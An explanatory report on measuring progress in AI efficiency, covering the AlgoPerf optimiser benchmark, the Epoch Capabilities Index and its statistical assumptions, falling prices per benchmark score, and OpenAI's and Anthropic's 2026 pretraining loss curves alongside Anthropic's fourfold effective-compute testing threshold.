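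The competition therefore has two sets of rules. Under external tuning, entrants specify one range of settings for all workloads. The organisers try five combinations from that range and count only the time of the fastest, so the compute spent on the other four does not affect the result. Under self-tuning, a method gets a single attempt, and any time it spends tuning its settings counts.

Entrants could still fit a method to the known workloads, and small changes to a network can reverse the ranking of two methods. On a small image benchmark, an optimiser called Nesterov had an error rate of 3.8 percent and beat AdamW, which had 4.1 percent. Dahl and colleagues then changed the spacing at which one block of the network scans the image. Nesterov's error rate rose to 7.3 percent, while AdamW's rose to 4.2 percent.

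To discourage such fragile methods, the organisers wrote three variants of each workload, for instance with a different activation function. They picked the test variants at random after entries closed. A method that failed on a variant also lost its credit for the original workload.

### From training times to a score

AlgoPerf summarises the times with a performance profile. For each workload, the organisers divide a method's time by that of the fastest method. The fastest has a ratio of 1, a method that takes twice as long has a ratio of 2, and one that misses the target has an infinite ratio. The profile, ρ(τ), is the share of workloads on which a method is within a factor τ of the fastest:

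ρ(τ) = (workloads with a ratio of τ or less) / (all workloads)

The score, B, is the average height of the profile between τ = 1 and τ = 4:

B = (1/3) × ∫₁⁴ ρ(τ) dτ

A workload with ratio r adds to the profile only from τ = r onwards, so it contributes (4 − r)/3 points, and the score is the average over all workloads. A method gets a full point on a workload where it is the fastest, and no points where it takes at least four times as long as the fastest method.

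Suppose that two methods compete on three workloads with a limit of ten hours each.

| Workload | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Speech | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| Translation | Misses the target | 9 hours |

The specialist is fastest on images and speech, so its profile starts at two-thirds and stays there. The generalist's profile starts at one-third, rises to two-thirds at τ = 1.33 because of speech, and reaches 1 at τ = 3 because of images. The scores are:

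Specialist: (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67

Generalist: (0.33 + 0.89 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.74

The generalist wins, but the specialist would win by two to one if first places were counted. The specialist would also win if the times were averaged. If the missed target counts as ten hours, the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three times) is 4.9 hours for the specialist and 7.6 for the generalist.

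Even the ranking by AlgoPerf score could reverse. If the specialist needed only one hour for images, the generalist would take six times as long and score zero on that workload, and its overall score would fall to 0.63.

### The first round: similar averages, different gains

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first round, in which ten teams entered 18 methods. Meta's Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimiser like Muon, won under external tuning. On average it took 28 percent less time than the baseline, NAdamW (a relative of AdamW), which is a gain of about 1.4x.

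Schedule-Free AdamW came second, cutting training time by 27 percent. It averages the network's parameters during training, so it does not need a planned decline in the learning rate. A separate version won under self-tuning, taking 8 percent less time than that contest's baseline.

Dividing the baseline's time by each method's time gives the gain on each workload.

| Workload | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW | Schedule-Free AdamW, self-tuning |
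|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Vision Transformer | 2.1x | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| Images, ResNet-50 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Speech, Conformer | 1.2x | 0.98x | 0.97x |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 1.05x | 0.83x | 0.74x |
| Translation | 1.1x | 2.6x | 0.89x |
| MRI scans | 1.5x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| Molecules | 2.3x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Advertising | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.0x |

The two leading methods have almost the same average gain, but a translation team would gain very little from Shampoo and a great deal from Schedule-Free AdamW. Schedule-Free AdamW would slow down a speech team's training. The type of network does not explain the differences, because Shampoo's gain was 1.1x on the translation workload and 2.1x on one of the image workloads, and both use Transformers.

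No method reached every target. Only Generalized Adam reliably reached the ResNet-50 target, and it missed the Conformer target. Shampoo and the baseline each reached the ResNet-50 target at least once in five repetitions, but a valid result required three. When calculating averages, Kasimbeg and colleagues treated a missed target as if it had been reached exactly at the time limit, which overstates the speed of methods that fail. CASPR Adaptive, a specialised entry, had valid results on only four of the eight workloads. It came third by average speed-up but eighth by score.

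Two self-tuning entries used an optimiser learned by computer from small tasks, which its designer intended for any task. Each averaged more than two and a half times the baseline's training time, even with the same generous treatment of missed targets.

The ranking was more stable than the individual gains. Shampoo would still have won if any one of seven workloads had been removed. Removing the molecule workload would have made Schedule-Free AdamW the winner, because CASPR Adaptive was so fast on that workload's variant that many rivals exceeded the fourfold limit and lost their credit. Ignoring all the variants would have swapped only two entries in the ranking, so Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended replacing the variants with one or two new workloads.

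### A language model joins the test in 2026

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer round with 13 self-tuning entries, four newer processors and a ninth workload, a language model. Each entry had to use the same settings on every workload, except for the number of examples per step. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW won with a score of 0.57, reaching six targets but missing the language model's.

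An entry based on AdEMAMix, which extends AdamW with a longer memory of past adjustments, came second. It phased in this memory over 500,000 steps, far more than any workload lasted, so it behaved like a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry phased the memory in quickly enough for it to take effect. Comparing this other entry and Muon with the second-place entry, all in the same software framework, shows how much their gains over AdamW vary.

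| Workload | AdEMAMix | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| Molecules | 1.3x | 3.4x |
| MRI scans | 0.84x | Missed |
| Translation | Missed | 1.2x |
| Advertising | Missed | 1.1x |
| Speech, Conformer | Missed | Missed |

None of the three reached the remaining targets. A researcher who tested AdEMAMix only on text would have found a 1.4x gain, but AdEMAMix missed the translation target with the same settings. The entries differed in their settings as well as their optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimisers.

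An optimiser's speed depends heavily on whether its settings are tuned for each workload. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimisers on all nine workloads. They compared each optimiser's average speed using the best shared combination with its average speed using the best combination for each workload, extrapolating some unfinished runs. Muon kept 47 percent of its speed with shared settings, while NAdamW kept 65.5 percent. As a result, Muon was about 1.3 times as fast as NAdamW with separate settings but 6 percent slower with shared ones, so developers would benefit from Muon's lead only if they could retune for every task.

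The time a step takes also depends on the network. A straightforward version of Muon took 96 percent longer per step than the NAdamW baseline on the advertising workload, which has large weight matrices, but only 1 percent longer on the molecular workload. Dividing the extra calculations among the processors can remove much of this extra time, so part of a measured gain depends on engineering.

Some entries probably missed targets more because of their software framework than their optimiser. Every entry that reached a speech target used PyTorch, and every entry that reached the Vision Transformer target used another framework, JAX. PyTorch entries took less than a third as long per step as the JAX baseline on speech, but at least 1.7 times as long on the Vision Transformer.

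A method that narrowly misses a target also scores no better than one that fails completely. If the targets had been 10 percent easier, the working version of AdEMAMix would have risen from twelfth place to second. But easing the targets by 10 percent saves much more time on some workloads than on others. The baseline reached the easier target in about 5 percent of its original time on the advertising workload, compared with 75 percent on the language model.

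### What AlgoPerf leaves out

AlgoPerf fixes the network and the data, so it excludes the largest gains found in language models, such as those from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer or training on better text. The first proposal for the rules included a separate contest for network designs, but that contest would not have tested portability between domains either, because a design would have had to do well on only one kind of task, such as translation between various pairs of languages.

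The choice of workloads also limits the test. Dahl and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, and with it game-playing programs, because it might need different methods. They also had no workload for video or image generation. They warn that popular networks and optimisers have evolved together, so Adam can be expected to work well on networks that people designed while using it. It might not work as well on very different designs.

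AlgoPerf's training runs are small. The longest time limit in the first round was about 65 hours on eight processors, whereas developers of the largest language models routinely run experiments that use orders of magnitude more compute than scoring an entire entry. The measured speed-ups may not hold at that scale, because the evidence conflicts on whether optimiser gains shrink in larger models.

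Scores from different rounds do not give a rate of progress because each score is relative to the other entries. Dahl and colleagues proposed tracking progress with the geometric mean of the best entry's training times. But the benchmark changed processors in 2026, so times measured since then are not directly comparable with the first round's unless someone reruns the older methods on the new machine.

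AlgoPerf scores do not reflect new capabilities. The targets are results that standard optimisers had already achieved, and timing stops as soon as a method matches them. A method that could go on to halve the error rate would score the same as one that reached the target equally quickly but could not improve further.

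## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one score from many benchmarks

AlgoPerf's organisers can compare training methods across domains because they hold the networks and the data fixed. Finished commercial models differ in methods, networks and data all at once, so researchers have to compare them by their test results. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score for each model. Researchers can then compare the scores with training compute to measure efficiency gains in general capability, provided that one number can describe general capability.

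### Linking models that never took the same test

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They predict a model's score on a benchmark with one equation:

score = σ(α × (M − D))

M is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope, α, determines how steeply scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark with a steep curve is likely to saturate quickly, while one with a shallow curve can separate models over a wider range.

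Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A takes only the easier benchmark and scores 50 percent, so its capability is 0. Model B takes both. It scores 73 percent on the easier one, so its capability is 1, and 27 percent on the harder one, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model C takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73 percent, so its capability is 3. A and C have no benchmark in common, but B's results put them on the same scale, and the equation predicts that C would score 95 percent on the easier benchmark.

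In practice the slopes are unknown too, so each benchmark needs results from several models that were also scored on other benchmarks. The researchers fitted all the values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

The units are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the index.

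Although the equation contains no dates, the capability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year. A fit that allows one change of pace gives 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after.

The original fit produced a single best value for each model, so the researchers had to improvise error bars by moving one model's capability away from its best value until the error of the whole fit had grown by 5 percent. In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry switched the index to a Bayesian model, which gives a probability distribution for each score. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, they did so because the uncertainty estimates are better justified and users can compare models directly. This matters near the top of the ranking, where intervals can overlap. In an earlier table from Epoch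 AI, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 (interval 152 to 158) and GPT-5.2 scored 152 (149 to 157). Better intervals do not show whether one number is enough, because the Bayesian model can still assume a single dimension, as the old one did.

### Reading an efficiency gain off the index

To get from capability to compute, the researchers assume a straight line:

M = k ln C + b

C is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because the models within each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or 9 points on the published index.

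With k fixed, b is whatever part of a model's capability its compute does not explain. Among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A sixfold gain each year is a doubling time of a little under five months. The researchers also tried several other methods.

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
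| k from the Llama families, most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| k from the Llama families, most efficient models | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| k from all models, most efficient models | 3.5x | 2.6x to 4.8x |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Direct comparison of similar models | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x |

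### Why the estimates differ so much

Most of the spread comes from k. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4x, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x. A low k raises the estimated gain in two ways, because more compute is needed to match a given improvement and more of the improvement is left for b to explain. The researchers do not know why Llama 3.1 has such a low k and are suspicious of it. In Epoch AI's table, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters in that family adds about ten points, but going from 70 billion to 405 billion adds fewer than three. The intervals on those scores are all more than 13 points wide, so the flattening could easily be noise.

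Estimating k from all models at once provides much more data but introduces a bias. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fitted effect of compute includes some of the effect of better methods. This makes the estimate of k, 0.22, too high and the estimated efficiency gain too low. The narrow interval of 2.6x to 4.8x accounts for statistical noise but not this bias, so it isn't a reason to prefer this estimate.

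The regression cannot reliably separate the effects of compute and date because the two rise together so closely. Its result of 20x implies a k of about 0.12, close to the suspect figure from Llama 3.1.

Direct comparison avoids k. The researchers grouped models within 0.3 units of each other and looked for later models that had used less compute. Only ten groups had enough models, and their results ranged from 2x to 400x a year. Pairs of models released close together can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

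The main estimate measures k on Llama models that score between 91 and 128 in Epoch AI's table, but applies it to models that score 150. This assumes that a tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points in both ranges, another weakness that the table does not reflect. The researchers say they lack the data to test whether the gain depends on scale, as the experiments on LSTMs and Transformers suggest it might.

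Some of the measured gain may not be a saving in training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes several changes that arrived at about the same time in 2024: more reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and more compute spent on each answer. If a model scores higher because it generates ten times as much text per question, b goes up, but part of the compute has only moved from training to use, where effective compute doesn't count it.

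Ho and colleagues found a 7.5-month doubling time for text prediction, or a gain of about 3x a year. The index's central estimate is higher, but its range easily includes 3x.

### How the choice of benchmarks sets the weights

The selection of benchmarks largely determines how much mathematics counts relative to, say, writing, so Epoch AI does not have to decide this explicitly. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would roughly double its influence on the fit, even though models would have answered no new questions. The researchers acknowledge this and think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. It also includes programming, general knowledge, a few tests with images or video, and one of story-writing. According to Epoch AI, the published index uses 41 benchmarks and has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering.

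The Epoch Capabilities Index measures how well one kind of system, the general-purpose language model, does on tests in many subjects. An ImageNet classifier or a Go program cannot take most of the tests, so neither can have a meaningful score. A method that made speech recognition or protein modelling ten times as efficient would not change any score unless it also improved the general-purpose models in the index. The index therefore does not combine the efficiency gains measured in vision, language and games.

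The benchmarks' weights also change with a model's capability. The sensitivity of a logistic curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score. This product falls from 0.25 at a score of 50 percent to less than 0.05 at 95 percent. In the simplified version of the index in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, puts a model at about 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 percent puts it at 176, give or take 4. Early models' index scores therefore depend mostly on easy tests such as WinoGrande, and recent models' scores on hard ones such as FrontierMath, so an efficiency gain measured over several years combines progress on different sets of tasks.

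Within the existing collection, the overall pace does not depend much on any particular benchmark. When the researchers dropped random subsets of the benchmarks 100 times, 95 percent of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. They also checked whether companies had been training for the tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies report than on others, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

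But measuring efficiency takes more than a stable ranking, because the calculation uses the distances between models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a similar statistical model of benchmark results to adjust AI prices for quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models (an agreement of 0.998), but it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. The trend itself was only 0.73 log points a year. Zhu's result concerns prices, but k and b also depend on the distances between models.

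### What a single dimension would prove

If one number, M, determined every benchmark score, the efficiency gain would be the same on every benchmark. Better methods could raise a model's mathematics and writing scores only by raising M, and the extra compute needed for that rise would be the same for both. A single multiplier would then be justified for everything the index covers, even if mathematics scores rose faster than writing scores, because the benchmarks' slopes would account for that difference.

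There is good evidence that one dimension explains much of the variation in models' benchmark scores. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a few components explained much of the variation in their study, and that within a model family these components rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two components explained most of the variation in nearly the same data that the index uses. The larger one corresponded roughly to the index. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

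The index also predicts results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² is 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes people. The index predicts time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so this is better evidence about programming than about capability in general.

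A good fit can also arise when efficiency gains are very unequal. Suppose that two abilities depend on compute and methods as follows:

Mathematics = 0.5c + 1.5a

Knowledge = 1.5c + 0.5a

Here c is the natural logarithm of compute and a is the quality of methods. If both grow by 1 each year, mathematics and knowledge both improve by exactly 2, so a single dimension fits the trend perfectly. But replacing a year of better methods with compute would require 20 times the compute in mathematics (c rises by 3) and only 1.4 times in knowledge (c rises by a third). An index that averaged the two abilities would give a gain of 2.7 times, which is wrong for both.

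Developers have increased compute and improved methods at the same time, so correlations among benchmark scores are weak evidence about efficiency. Models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute would be more informative, because only c would vary. The researchers had enough data for three such model families.

### Models with similar scores and different strengths

The separate indices for mathematics and software show moderate differences. In September 2026, Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave these scores:

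| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Not given | 167 |

The order of the two models reverses in software. Epoch AI reports a pace of 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. At that pace, Astra's six-point difference between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress. With the k from the Llama families, it corresponds to about 4.5 times as much training compute. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that a gap of a few points on the index can correspond to a large multiple of training compute.

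For several generations, Claude models have done better on software benchmarks than expected from their overall scores, and worse on mathematics, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was no more than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Rates of progress differ as well. Epoch AI compared trends in the index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. Progress on the first three sped up when reasoning models arrived, with a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models, but progress on WeirdML did not. Epoch AI suggests that companies had concentrated on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. If so, a multiplier estimated from the index after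 2024 could overstate progress on tasks that are harder to check. WeirdML alone is weak evidence for this, because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) refits the data with more than one dimension and arrives at four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks independently), and older question-answering tests. The best models had passed every human group in the comparison on scientific knowledge, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently, so their exact positions are uncertain.

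Models that lead the index can still fall short on actual work. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in the November round met the standard. The six included the successors of both October leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then held the top two places on the index.

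The tasks come from one research organisation, so, like the benchmarks, they are not a sample of all work. But Hong and colleagues give general reasons to expect benchmark scores to overstate how well models do real work: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

Selecting different tasks can also change the general score. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. They chose the fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering.

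### The falling price of a fixed score

Another way to track progress is by the price of a fixed level of performance. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13x a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives separate rates of 16x to 19x a year for the mathematics benchmarks and 7x to 10x for game-based puzzles. Over three years, the slowest of these rates would cut the price by a factor of about 340 and the fastest by nearly 6,900. The games are puzzles for general-purpose AI models, so the figures don't cover specialised programs such as Stockfish or KataGo.

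GPQA Diamond is the only science benchmark of the five. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a 75 percent score on it fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 725-fold drop, or at least 80x a year. This was a particularly fast fall, not the benchmark's average. Across all five benchmarks, the price of a given score falls at about 75x a year when models first reach it, but at 4.7x a year two years later. An earlier study by Epoch AI found rates from 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level of performance. As with image classifiers, the measured rate can depend more on the target score than on the domain.

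These rates track the cost of using a model, not the efficiency of training it. That cost also depends on hardware, competition and profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until rivals catch up, which would explain some of the early fall. A reader of their article added that investors may be subsidising prices. A developer can also make a model cheaper to use by spending more on training, for instance by training a small model for much longer.

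The measured price trend also depends on which prices are tracked. Roodman tracked the cheapest model that could reach a score, whereas Zhu tracked posted prices across 3,208 models from 86 providers. Zhu found that, with quality held constant, the price per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or only about 2x. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models were increasing token use faster than the price per token fell.

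## Laboratories' own yardsticks: the fourfold threshold and the 2026 loss curves

Outside researchers infer efficiency gains from published scores and rough estimates of training compute. A laboratory knows how much compute it used to train its models and can use its old methods to train models of a new size. Anthropic based a safety rule on such measurements in 2023, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published the pretraining loss of their models over several years. Pretraining loss is a model's loss before the training that turns it into an assistant. Pretraining loss and capability scores often differ on how much better one model is than another, so a laboratory can calculate very different efficiency gains from the same two models, depending on which measure it uses.

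### A safety test at every fourfold rise

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) committed the company to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvement in training techniques, and proposed tracking it with measures such as loss. Doubling both compute and training efficiency would therefore trigger the tests, as would quadrupling compute alone. Fine-tuning and new tools can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss, so Anthropic also promised tests every three months.

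In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said that the model improved on Claude 3 Opus but did not reach the fourfold threshold. It solved 64 percent of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38 percent for Opus. Some readers of the announcement thought a threshold that allowed such a jump was too high. One suggested that Anthropic should predict such results and revisit the threshold if a model did at least 10 percent better than predicted.

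Other readers asked what Anthropic was counting. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 100 units of compute and the best balance of model size and training text. It then trains a smaller model on far more text, using 300 units, and gets about the same performance from a model that takes less compute to run. Its third model is larger, well balanced and trained with 900 units. Each step triples compute, which is below the fourfold threshold, so neither would trigger a test, even though the third model improves on the first by as much as a ninefold increase in compute allows.

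That holds if effective compute means physical compute multiplied by a fixed factor for the quality of the architecture. If it means the compute the reference method would need to match a model's performance, the first two models have equal effective compute and the last has nine times as much, which does trigger the tests. Anthropic had not published enough detail for outsiders to tell which calculation it used. The difference mattered for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose lower price suggested it was a relatively small model trained on a lot of text.

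Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the factor of four but applied it to automated tests in domains relevant to risk, so the threshold was closer to a separate multiplier for each domain than to a single one for AI in general. The revision also required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

### OpenAI's loss curve bends in 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to compress or predict a very large body of data. He wants laboratories to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

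OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, held out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 0.732 for an internal model. These figures measure how well the models predict one company's code, and the rate of progress could be different on novels or medical records.

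In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI concedes its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and a loss not corrected for token length would hide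 some of the progress made then. That could make the flat part of the curve look flatter than it was, but it would not explain the steep part.

### From loss to effective compute

A loss seven times as steep does not mean that effective compute is growing seven times as fast. If removable loss falls as a power of compute with exponent a, and L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, the rise in effective compute between two models is

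((L_old − L₀) / (L_new − L₀))^(1/a)

OpenAI has not published the exponent a or the loss floor L₀ for its code. As an illustration, one can use the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small Transformers, start from a loss of 0.90 and try two values for the floor.

| Assumed floor, L₀ | Yearly rise in effective compute when loss falls by 0.022 | When loss falls by 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
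| 0 | 1.3x | 7.7x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | About 200x |

The floor makes little difference to the slow period but an enormous difference to the fast one. Loss can still show the direction of the change. Under a power law, steady exponential growth in effective compute makes loss fall ever more slowly, because each tenfold rise removes the same share of the loss that remains above the floor. If loss fell more steeply instead, effective compute must have grown much faster than before, provided the law held.

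The rates in the slow period are also surprisingly low. Ho and colleagues' doubling time of 7.5 months implies that algorithms alone raise effective compute about threefold a year. Either the borrowed exponent is wrong for OpenAI's code, or OpenAI's base models were improving much more slowly than the general pace.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for the latter. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months separate Spud from the training of GPT-6.2 Astra, by gw's estimate, and outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months. That leaves room for OpenAI to have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then made use of the extra computing power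 it had acquired in the meantime. gw does not say that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

If this is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the pace of research than either line. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.23 in four years, or 0.057 a year, so the recent rate is less than three times the average. Some of the recent fall would also come from larger training runs rather than better methods, but loss reflects A × C, so the curve alone does not show how much each factor contributed.

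### Anthropic's curve and its training compute

Anthropic responded with its own figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But Kaplan sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

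机器之心 reports from the published charts that the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. An unreleased internal model had reached 0.225 by November 2026. These numbers are not comparable with OpenAI's because the two companies measure loss on different data.

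The figures allow a rough check, in hindsight, of whether the step from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet crossed the fourfold threshold. With the same borrowed exponent, effective compute rose 1.8-fold if the floor is zero and 7.3-fold if it is 0.2. The rise passes fourfold when the floor is about 0.16. Anthropic could measure the exponent and the floor for its own data, so it was much better placed to judge this, but outsiders could not check its judgement.

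Physical compute would have been a poor substitute for effective compute. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent capability growth. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic later confirmed that these totals include reinforcement learning. A reply to that post argues that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

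Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define which models their safety rules cover, so a developer can now be at the frontier and below the threshold. Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10^25. Kaplan expects that a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies need compute for experiments and for generating training data, which the total for a single training run doesn't include.

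### One pair of models, several efficiency gains

Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to show what loss does not measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss but scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores only 137. A limit on loss alone would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is the stronger model.

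Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. An internal model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

One can convert both yardsticks into effective compute and compare the results. For loss, the table below uses the formula given earlier, with floors of 0 and 0.5. For capability, it uses the effect of compute that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated from Meta's Llama models, where one unit equals about 24 points on the index. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are 0.917 units, so the rise is

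e^(0.917 / 0.168) ≈ 230

| From | To | Effective compute, by loss | Effective compute, by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3 | 1.0x to 1.1x | 230x |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | 1.4x to 2.2x | 12x |
| GPT-4.5 | o3 | 0.5x to 0.7x | 20x |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1x | 14x |

If both models in a pair used the same amount of training compute, these numbers are also the efficiency gains. OpenAI's methods would then appear to have become twenty times as efficient between GPT-4.5 and o3 if capability is held fixed, but less efficient if loss is held fixed. A factor below 1 means that the newer model needs more compute for the same result.

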